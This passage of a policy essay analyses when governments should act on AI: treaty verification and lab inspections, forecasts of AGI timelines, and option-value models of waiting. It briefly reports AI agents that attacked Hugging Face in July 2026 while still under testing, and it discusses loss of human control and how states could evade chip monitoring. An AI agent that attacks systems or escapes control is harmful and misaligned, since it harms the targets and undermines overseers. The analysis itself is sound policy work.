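The estimate is an informed judgement, since nobody has built such a system at scale. But Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions, for example that developers could spread a training run over many small data centres and that better algorithms would quickly reduce the computation needed. The estimate also assumes a serious effort, and that assumption is weaker. More than a year later, Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, still described the people working on this technology as "a small group of engineers". In November 2026, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) that the methods vary in maturity and need further research and testing. On this evidence, most of the "few years"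 of work remains to be done.

Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately, according to the 2026 *Summary* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. MIRI considers chips that report their own location further off, because a well-equipped government could extract a chip's secret key and use it to fake the signal. Methods that infer what a chip is doing from its power use are hard to secure against deliberate deception.

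This leaves a period in which states could enforce a crude limit but not a precise one. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would let them reopen. He says he is not an expert, but his view fits MIRI's account. The main danger of neglecting verification technology may be that the only agreement available in an emergency is one that very few governments would sign.

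### Inspectors inside the labs

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that a slowdown does not have to wait for new technology. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question employees, examine the hardware, and read internal messages, code and records of computer use. Most AI companies already log this information for their own purposes. The article argues that this access would let inspectors enforce quite detailed limits, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves.

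The argument is fairly strong on access. The INF Treaty shows how fast two governments can put inspectors in place once they have agreed. The Pentagon set up an inspection agency in January 1988, a month after the signing, and inspections began that July. Thirty Americans then lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. But they were looking for missiles, while an inspector in an AI company would have to use the company's own records to judge whether a particular job was forbidden research or permitted safety work. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could have AI agents, including the company's own, read the records, but relying on a tool that the company controls would be unwise. As with the chemical plants, the United States might also need new legislation before it could force private companies to admit foreign officials.

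Secrecy is the proposal's weakest point. AI Frontiers replies that AI companies leak so badly, through spies, hackers and staff who change jobs, that official inspection would reveal little more. That may be true of some research ideas, but a rival that can search all of a company's code could learn much more than one that may have stolen part of it. The article compares its plan to American and Russian inspections of nuclear warheads, but those inspectors counted warheads under covers and did not see the designs. Daley warns more generally that whatever reassures one side also exposes the other. He adds that a country that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to accept any monitoring, and such a country would lose the most from open access.

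Inspectors inside known companies would not see a secret project elsewhere, which was the IAEA's problem in Iraq. AI Frontiers proposes auditing chip makers and comparing their output with the chips at declared sites, then checking satellite images and electricity use. This is a reasonable answer for very large projects, because chip production is so concentrated. It is less convincing for a training run that a government splits among many small data centres. MIRI expects close monitoring of large sites to encourage this form of cheating.

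Harack and colleagues agree that states could set up checks by people comparatively quickly, but they consider such checks too leaky and unreliable to support an agreement on their own. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because under the AI Frontiers proposal the two countries would use the time gained to develop better tools. Whole-lab inspection could probably work as a stopgap if both governments were frightened enough to accept the loss of secrets, and inspections might then begin within a year of signature. The proposal would not shorten the negotiations before signature, which took six years for the INF Treaty.

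### The current pace of diplomacy

The UN has moved quickly by its own standards, but only to set up bodies for advice and discussion. An advisory body that the Secretary-General convened in 2023 recommended a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Governments endorsed both in September 2024, and the General Assembly created them in August 2025. On 12 February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, and they first met in March. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the first dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The experts wrote the report in only three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The first dialogue took place 21 months after governments endorsed the idea.

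Neither the UN's AI panel nor its AI dialogue has any power over AI developers. The founding resolution, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), excludes military AI, bars the panel from prescribing policy and limits the dialogue to two days a year. Even so, the United States called the panel a "significant overreach" and forced a vote on the panel's members, which it lost by 117 to 2, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

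Nearly 170 states took part in the Geneva dialogue. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found little common ground in the states' statements except on wider access to AI technology. The states offered very little on a forum for keeping AI from endangering peace or security. The next dialogue is in May 2027. The UN process may eventually help governments agree on the facts, but they are not using it to negotiate limits on AI.

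Talks between the United States and China matter more for verification, because those two countries would have to inspect each other. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

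Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that the process will take at least one to two years and produce a loose set of arrangements, such as technical channels between expert bodies, rather than a single arms-control treaty. It also notes that responsibility for AI in China is spread over many ministries and agencies, none of which has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Until China gives some body that job, American evaluators will have no obvious counterpart to work with on agreeing tests or danger thresholds.

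## Working back from a capability forecast to a start date

A government can work out when to start building a measure by taking the date when the danger is forecast to arrive and counting back roughly as long as the measure takes to build. Both estimates are uncertain, so each possible start date gives a probability of being ready in time.

### The calculation

1. Name the capability that the measure is for. "Advanced AI" is too vague to forecast, while "AI that can break into a well-defended company network without help" is specific enough.
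2. Get a probability distribution for its arrival, meaning a set of possible dates with a probability for each.
3. Estimate the lead time in the same way, as a range with probabilities.
4. Add up the probability of all the combinations in which the measure is ready first.

Let T be the number of months until the capability arrives, L the lead time in months, and s the delay before work starts. The measure is ready s + L months from now, so the chance of being ready in time is P(s + L < T).

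In an invented example, the capability arrives in 12, 36 or 72 months, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The lead time is 24 or 48 months, with equal probability. If work starts now and takes 24 months, it finishes in time unless the capability arrives at 12 months, so the chance is 0.7. If it takes 48 months, it finishes in time only if the capability arrives at 72 months, so the chance is 0.3. The overall chance of finishing in time is the average of the two, 0.5.

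| Plan | Months until the measure works | Chance of being ready in time |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 24 or 48 | 0.5 |
| Start in 18 months | 42 or 66 | 0.3 |
| Start in 18 months, after preparation that cuts the lead time by 12 months | 30 or 54 | 0.5 |

A government that isn't ready to commit to a rule can therefore spend the 18 months on standards, hiring and test methods, and be no worse off than if it had started at once. If it does nothing in that time, its chance falls to 0.3.

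The example slightly overstates the value of preparation. Cutting the lead time by 12 months makes up for an 18-month delay only because no arrival date in the example falls within the remaining six months. In general, each month cut from the lead time makes up for exactly one month of delay.

The formula also gives the latest start date for a given chance of being ready. Work must begin less than 12 months from now for a 50% chance, and less than 24 months from now for a 30% chance. No start date gives better than a 50% chance, because a measure with a two-year lead time won't help if the capability arrives in a year. The government would need a quicker measure for that case.

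Setting a deadline from a forecast also requires choosing a probability of arrival. Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI want governments to use the date by which there is a 10% chance of arrival, rather than a 50% chance, because they think human extinction is at stake. That is reasonable if the harm is that severe and the measure imposes little burden, but it would be a poor rule to apply to every AI law.

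The calculation also treats T and L as unrelated. In practice, rapid progress may frighten a government into working faster, but it may also make the government's half-finished tests obsolete.

### How far the forecasts have moved

Forecasters often mean different things by a "timeline". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, distinguishes the time until someone develops a system with a particular capability, the time until that system affects the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Even "AI that can program" covers several capabilities. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI systems can handle programming tasks about 20 times longer when the results are easy to check than they can on a standard set of test tasks. It reports an earlier expectation of a factor of four.

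The AI Futures Project publishes unusually detailed forecasts and revises them often. Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have given dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks. The dates below come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They are medians, so the forecaster thought AGI was as likely to arrive before each date as after it.

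| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In 2026 the forecasts began to move earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 that spring. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

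Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, had previously given only a 50% chance that it would happen before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028.

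The main new evidence for Lifland and his co-authors was a report on Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, the forecasters calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

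Outsiders can't fully check this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The new forecast also depends on the method. The group's extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028, and several of them rely on the same data, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks.

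Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. The forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. In the spring, before METR's report, the Redwood Research post raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

These revisions greatly affect start dates. Suppose an American agency needs three years to make a rule. If it had started in January 2026, it would have finished about two years before Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time and six years before Lifland's. If it starts in December 2026, it will finish in December 2029. On the November forecast, there is a 35–65% chance that the capability will arrive at least two years before then. The forecast moved by years in ten months, much faster than any agency could adjust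 its work.

### The case for slower arrival

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November revision but thinks it goes too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and its governance, rejects the idea of a sudden take-off. In *AI will not "launch" again*, Bryson (2026) predicted in September that none would happen in the next six months, and argued that elections, climate change and extreme inequality deserved more attention. She thinks superintelligence has been under way since people invented writing. Her view is a useful warning against treating AI progress as a single event, but most laws take longer than six months to develop, so her prediction could be correct without changing any start date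 by much.

Another argument for delay is that AI's effects may lag behind its capabilities. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, points out in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* that governments and armies have evolved over decades and could not simply plug in a superintelligent computer. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 expert panel expected AI to assist in only 18% of American working hours by 2030.

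How much this lag helps depends on the rule. Policymakers can time a rule about AI in hospitals or the army to the later date, when those institutions start to rely on AI. Rules about AI systems that hack computers or automate AI research are needed earlier, because the harm can begin inside the company that built the system. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested.

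Forecasters' track records give some reason to doubt the slower forecasts. In 2022, AI experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, expected it in 2035. A Google system reached that standard in July 2025. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated its pace the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and AI company leaders had slightly overestimated it. He suggests that what company leaders predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

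But 18 months is a short test, and a period of fast progress favours people who predicted it. The AI Futures Project's forecasts were too fast over much of the same period. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. They then underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026. A government should probably give real weight to arrival in 2027 or 2028 and still plan for arrival in the 2030s.

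### Planning for a single date

The scenario that Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading shows how a date can mislead. *AI 2027* describes superhuman AI arriving in 2027 because Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) considered that the most likely single year, but their medians were later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as Kokotajlo's did. In January 2026 he gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after 2195.

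Many readers took 2027 as a firm prediction. After the AI Futures Project published new forecasts, it complained that several newspapers had overstated the delay by comparing the old most likely year with the new median. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, welcomed the change as proof that nobody should have taken the scenario so seriously, and reported that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan felt misled. By November 2026 the group's forecast was back to 2027. An official who had treated 2027 as a deadline, then relaxed when the headlines announced a postponement, would have lost about a year.

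The invented example can mislead in the same way. The median arrival date is 36 months away and the average lead time is also 36 months, so a planner with only those two numbers would expect work started today to finish just as the capability arrived. The planner would miss the 30% chance that the capability arrives within a year and the 30% chance that it takes six years.

A 2022 essay for people working on AI governance compared plans for a world in which AGI was 5 to 10 years away with plans for one in which it was 15 to 20 years away. For the shorter period, it favoured working directly with the few leading AI companies, recruiting senior researchers and accepting riskier projects, since there would be no time to wait for better ones. For the longer period, it favoured training more people, building up AI safety research in China and working with national governments.

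A commenter objected that nobody knows enough to have "a timeline" and that strategies should be judged over the whole distribution of possible dates. The commenter argued that moving the median by two years changes the chance of AGI by any given year by only a few percentage points. The commenter added that risky projects, which do damage if AGI comes late, look attractive only to people who are overconfident about an early date. One author agreed that large funders should plan for the whole distribution, but replied that a single person or organisation can't, and does better to aim to solve its part of the problem by a chosen year.

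For governments, the commenter is mostly right. A government can pursue several measures at once, and it will still be responsible if the capability arrives ten years later than expected. Mowshowitz similarly concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year.

But the claim about a few percentage points holds only when the forecast is very spread out. If every arrival date in the invented example moves two years later, the chance of being ready rises from 0.5 to 0.85. Planning over the whole distribution can also take into account that some dates may be more dangerous than others. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the world's total catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. This is a reason to give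 early arrival more weight than its probability alone would suggest.

The 2022 essay expected little from governments before 2030, giving a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect. Its example of a strong measure was forcing companies to keep their most advanced models isolated during training. It said that strong American policy would require a large shift in public opinion, which would probably take more than seven years. Another commenter disagreed, expecting governments to play a central role as soon as anyone got close to advanced AI.

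By the essay's own standard, its forecast has held so far. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires that kind of isolation, and the American government's pre-release testing is voluntary. But governments have become involved much sooner than the essay's advice assumed. Within four years of the essay, the EU had passed its law, Britain and the United States had created testing institutes, and American senators had drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. Experts and superforecasters now give a 50% chance that a major government will restrict the release of an AI system by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. An advocate who gave up on national policy in 2022 because AGI seemed close would have missed most of this activity.

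## Weighing the value of waiting against the cost of delay

A government may do better to wait before committing to a measure, even when it could have the measure ready in time. New evidence may show that the danger is smaller than people feared, or that a different rule would work better. The option value of waiting is what a government gains by keeping a decision open until it knows more. It has to weigh that gain against the harm that happens while it waits.

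### Where the idea comes from

The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). A common example is a forest that a government could clear for farmland but could never restore. The government knows roughly what the crops would be worth, but not whether the forest contains valuable genetic information.

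In an example from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, keeping a forest permanently is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140. If the two outcomes are equally likely, committing now to keep the forest permanently is worth 190 on average. Waiting to find out before deciding is worth 230, the average of 320 and 140. Suppose clearing the forest today is worth 210. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would compare that with 190 and wrongly favor clearing, because it would leave out the option of waiting, which is worth more than either.

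Waiting has this option value only if the decision is hard to undo, the outcome is uncertain and relevant information will emerge over time. Option value does not rule out irreversible actions. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that it reduces the benefits of acting, which a government then weighs against the costs as usual.

In the forest example, clearing the land was the irreversible act, so option value was a reason to protect the forest. People who apply the same reasoning to a new law treat passing the law as the irreversible act, so option value becomes a reason to delay protection.

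### Pindyck's two irreversibilities

The economist Robert Pindyck pointed out that environmental policy usually involves two kinds of irreversible act. A power company that has to install equipment to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the smoke proves harmless, which favours waiting. But pollution can do lasting damage, which favours acting now. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) compares the two with a small model.

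In the model, companies emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year (E). The pollutant builds up in the environment and decays at 2% a year (δ). Each accumulated ton does $20 of damage a year (θ). In ten years (T), the government will learn whether the yearly damage per ton from then on is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. Ending all emissions costs an unrecoverable $2 billion (K). The discount rate (r), which converts future money into today's, is 4%.

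The present value of the damage from emissions that never stop is Eθ / [r(r + δ)], or 300,000 × 20 / (0.04 × 0.06), which is $2.5 billion. Ending them costs $2 billion, so the policy has a net value of $0.5 billion. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, that positive net value would be enough to justify the policy.

The alternative is to wait ten years and adopt the policy only if the damage turns out to be $30 a ton. (The policy is worth its cost at that point if the damage is at least $16.) Pindyck compares what waiting saves with what it costs:

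- **Saving from waiting:** K(1 − ½e^(−rT)) = $1.330 billion. The government keeps its $2 billion for ten years, and there is only a 50% chance that it will ever have to spend it.
- **Cost of waiting:** Eθ / [r(r + δ)] × (1 − e^(−rT)) + Eθ_low / [2r(r + δ)] × e^(−rT) = $0.824 billion + $0.419 billion = $1.243 billion. The $0.824 billion is the damage from ten more years of emissions. The $0.419 billion is the expected damage from emissions after that if the figure is $10, since the government then never adopts the policy.

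Waiting is better by $0.087 billion, even though the policy passes the ordinary test. But the margin is less than 5% of what the policy costs, and a small change can reverse it. If the pollutant decays at 1% a year instead of 2%, the saving from waiting is still $1.330 billion, but the cost of waiting rises to $1.492 billion, so acting now is better by $0.162 billion.

Neither irreversibility outweighs the other in general. In a fuller version of the model, where the government can act at any time and the damage figure keeps fluctuating, Pindyck found that a policy's benefits had to be more than twice its cost before it was worth adopting, even though the pollutant never decayed. But according to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), with realistic climate figures the lasting harm typically outweighs the value of waiting. Uncertainty alone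 is therefore not a reason to wait or to act, because the decision depends on weighing both irreversibilities.

### The "good news principle"

In Pindyck's model, a wider range of possible damage favours waiting over acting early. If the damage will turn out to be $0 or $40 a ton, instead of $10 or $30, the average is still $20, but the advantage of waiting grows from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion.

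This is because a government facing high damage adopts the policy under either plan. The plans differ permanently only when damage turns out to be low and the government that acted early has spent $2 billion for very little benefit. The lower the damage in that case, the more it regrets having acted. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", meaning that for a given average, only the good outcome affects the value of waiting.

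This principle holds only while the average stays the same, so it would be easy to misuse in an argument about AI. Raising the worst-case damage estimate without lowering the best-case estimate raises the average. If the high figure rises from $30 to $50 and the low one stays at $10, the average becomes $30. Under the same formulas, with today's damage also at $30, acting now is then better by about $0.33 billion.

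### What changes when a policy can be reversed

Pindyck also considers a government that can repeal the policy after ten years and recover part of the $2 billion, for instance because companies can stop paying for compliance. If damage turns out to be low, repeal is worthwhile only if the government recovers more than 62.5% of the cost, because otherwise the renewed pollution does more harm than the recovered money is worth.

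If 90% of the cost is recoverable, the saving from waiting falls from $1.330 billion to $0.726 billion, because acting early risks much less money. The cost of waiting also falls, to $0.824 billion, so acting now is better by $0.098 billion. Acting now becomes better than waiting once about 75% of the cost is recoverable.

The right time for a rule depends partly on how drafters write it. A duty to report incidents mostly costs companies staff time, and they stop paying for that once the rule is repealed. If a licensing rule drives a research laboratory abroad, that loss is much harder to reverse. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, makes repeal easier but does not recover what companies have already spent.

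### Rinehart's case against early AI bills

Will Rinehart (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AI in *The Value of Waiting*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He borrows the term "real option" from finance, where it means a company's right, but not obligation, to invest later. He argues that regulators have such an option too, since they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know where the problems are. A hasty law removes that flexibility, and he would count the loss among the law's drawbacks.

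He adds that AI would still be governed during the wait. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also points to consumer protection law, product recall powers and many discrimination cases. He concedes that companies dislike the uncertainty, but thinks badly designed state laws could be worse. He would leave speculative risks to the federal government, and says that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention".

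The main problem is that Rinehart counts only one of the two kinds of irreversibility. He includes the harm of committing to a bad law but has no term for irreversible harm from waiting. In Pindyck's model, that amounts to calculating the benefit of waiting and setting the loss from waiting to zero. The benefit is always positive, so anyone using this method would always wait, even when waiting would be disastrous.

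Existing law is his best answer, since it reduces the harm done while legislators wait. It works where courts can repair the harm, since an applicant whom a hiring program wrongly rejects can sue and win compensation. The answer is much weaker when the harm is large, sudden or permanent. California sued OpenAI under general laws four months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Those laws let the state seek penalties but had not prevented the attack.

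Rinehart also assumes that governments will be able to act when they want to. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, cautions that a real option requires a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a meaningful decision at the end. A company that postpones buying software usually has all three. A legislature may not have the votes later, and nothing limits the downside of a catastrophe. Rinehart's point about detection supports some early action, because somebody has to build the means of detection before there is anything to detect.

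None of this rescues a bad bill. If the harm is gradual, visible and repairable, and compliance is expensive, Rinehart's conclusion is probably right.

### Fitting Pindyck's model to AI

Most of the terms in the model have a rough counterpart in AI.

| In Pindyck's model | In AI | What it means for timing |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly emissions | New models released and new uses adopted each year | The faster they grow, the more a delay costs |
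| Stock of pollutant | Systems in use, copies downloaded and people who depend on them | A larger stock makes late control harder |
| Decay rate | How quickly people can undo the exposure or harm | High for a chatbot that its maker can switch off; close to zero for a model that anyone can download |
| Damage per ton | Harm from each system or use | Unknown now; tests and incidents provide evidence |
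| Sunk cost of the policy | Compliance spending, delayed products, research that moves abroad, backlash | The higher it is, the stronger the case for waiting |
| Recoverable share of the cost | What companies and the public get back after repeal | The higher it is, the stronger the case for acting now |
| Ten-year delay | Time until the next realistic chance to decide | Waiting is worth most if the answer comes soon |

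The last row strengthens the case for waiting. If the government in Pindyck's example learned the damage figure after one year instead of ten, the same formulas would put the advantage of waiting at $0.34 billion, about four times the ten-year figure. AI changes fast, and a year of testing could be very informative. But legislators would have to know what they were going to learn from that year of testing and be willing to act on the result.

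The comparison fails in four cases. One is harm that ends all later choices. In the model, the government still has the same powers in year ten. If people permanently lost control of AI systems, there would be no later decision to preserve. A government that wanted to keep its options open would then have reason to prevent the harm, even if that meant adopting a rule that proved unnecessary.

Harm may also come before the review date. The pollution in Pindyck's example does damage at a steady pace, whereas an AI system might do little harm until it gains a particular capability and a great deal soon afterwards. A simple correction is to add the expected loss from a sudden disaster to the cost of waiting, counting only disasters that the policy would have prevented. In Pindyck's example, a 1% chance of a loss with a present value of $10 billion adds $0.1 billion to that cost, which is enough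 to make acting now the better choice.

Lead times matter for the same reason. When the danger has an arrival date, a government that waits two years for evidence and then needs three years to build a rule will have no rule in place for five years. In the original model, a lead time doesn't change the decision if the costs and benefits of a policy both begin when it takes effect, because the delay shrinks both by the same proportion.

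Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, conclude from this that governments have to build and fund their options. They oppose heavy regulation for now but want governments to start hiring experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers. If that work begins only when the risks are unmistakable, they argue, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. Their account of the option is better than Rinehart's because it includes the resources needed to maintain it. But they go too far in saying that governments should spend almost unlimited money and political capital on it. A legislature that uses up its goodwill on preparation may have none left when it needs to pass the rule itself.

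The remaining difficulty is that the government in Pindyck's model learns the damage figure by waiting, whether or not anyone pollutes, whereas some facts about AI may become known only when people use it.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists who have modelled AI itself disagree about whether to slow its adoption, largely because they make different assumptions about learning. They mostly study how fast society should adopt AI, so they treat adoption, rather than legislation, as the irreversible act.

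Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy that can switch to a new technology one sector at a time. The technology makes output grow faster but may turn out to be disastrous. Their numerical example assumes the following:

- There is a 20% chance that a disaster will happen at some point. If so, it arrives after 20 years on average.
- When it arrives, half of the sectors that use the technology cannot give it up.
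- The damage in each sector is one to five times the sector's output.
- People learn about the danger as time passes, however much or little they use the technology.

Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. By their formula, the probability falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. Society should therefore adopt the technology first in the least dangerous sectors and speed up as it grows more confident. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

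Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a more capable technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. They assume that it does more damage when it goes wrong, and when output is growing fast, a short delay sacrifices little output compared with everything still to come. The result reverses if the possible damage is small relative to the benefits.

In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A government could improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. The 40 or 60 years should not be read as a timetable, because Acemoglu and Lensman chose the numbers as an illustration and call their work a first attempt, to be interpreted with caution.

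*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that harm shows up only when people use AI, and shows up sooner the more they use it. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, does damage of 4 in each if it is harmful, and has a 30% chance of being harmful. Using it in the first period loses 0.2 on average, but wide use reveals whether it is harmful. If people can abandon AI when it proves harmful, the second period adds 0.7 on average, from a 70% chance of a benefit of 1. The total is a gain of 0.5 (ignoring discounting), so it is worth adopting AI quickly in order to learn.

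If they cannot abandon AI, they take a net loss of 3 in the second period whenever it is harmful, so the same rapid adoption loses 0.4 on average. Gans therefore finds that irreversibility should make optimists more cautious. Mild pessimists may still want some early use, because they would otherwise never find out that they were wrong.

Fisher and Hanemann saw the same problem in 1985. They distinguished learning that requires development, such as drilling a well to find out if there is oil, from learning through separate research, such as studying a plant's medicinal properties. They thought research was usually the relevant case for environmental harm. Even when learning does require development, they added, a little may reveal most of what there is to know, in which case society need not develop everything to learn it.

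Both kinds of learning apply to AI. A laboratory test can show whether a model can break into a computer network, so there is little reason to release the model to find out, but no test before release can show what years of talking to chatbots do to teenagers. Gans says that laboratory learning is weakest where AI interacts with human behaviour, such as in education and social media. For those uses, a limited release with good monitoring probably teaches more than a ban. Laboratory learning also carries risk, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

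### A limit on the speed of scaling

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It studies how a regulator should control a company that may know more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others. The paper proposes an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up the development or deployment of its technology by each date. The regulator raises the cap as the evidence improves and leaves it unchanged if the news is bad.

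Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee. Whatever the company knows, and however strongly it favours its own gains, society does at least as well on average as if the regulator had chosen the pace itself. The proof relies on the company being more eager to scale than society is. If the company goes slower than the cap, it must have a reason to be careful, and society benefits from that caution even more than the company does. The regulator therefore does not need to tax or fine a company that stays below the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the rules with this guarantee, the cap is the only one that the regulator will never have a reason to abandon later.

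The result depends on several assumptions:

- The technology is either good or bad for society, and the regulator starts with a probability for each.
- Nobody can reduce the scale of the technology once it has grown.
- The company knows at least as much as the regulator.
- The regulator can measure the scale, enforce the cap and work out the best pace given what it knows.
- There is one company, with no rival at home or abroad.

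Most governments do not yet have a regulator that can measure scale and enforce a cap, so the theorem does not show that they could impose a good speed limit now. It does support rules that tighten or loosen with the evidence over a fixed ban or permission. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be. They think the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on large AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them has taught people a great deal. That judgement fits their theory, though the June 2026 version of their paper came out a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

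Slowing down can also give researchers time to make the technology safer, which is a separate benefit from learning how dangerous it is. The time needed depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works through a scenario in which a regulator promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay development by no more than 12 months. The risk from the most advanced model would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. Even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety, that would take at least 17 months.

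Development at full speed takes 18 months in this scenario, so the regulator has 30 months in all. It can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. The figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, but the reasoning holds for other numbers. If safety research is unproductive, a short pause achieves little, and a strict cap on risk requires a long pause.

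The 12-month limit exists because a rival might catch up. Competition weakens the case for waiting, but Pindyck's model leaves this out because his government has no rival that gains from its restraint. Ordinary option theory predicts that investors will hold back when the outcome is very uncertain. Yet Tan (2025) observes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AI could fail catastrophically. Tan explains this as a race to move first, in which a failure could ruin far more than the money invested. A country that slows down alone may lose its lead and still face the danger from its rival's systems, so it gains much less from waiting than it would if both countries agreed to wait.

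## Deciding how much evidence to require before acting

AI capabilities usually advance faster than evidence about their dangers. A government that acts before it has good evidence may adopt rules that prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for better evidence, it may leave people unprotected. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments commissioned the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to it.

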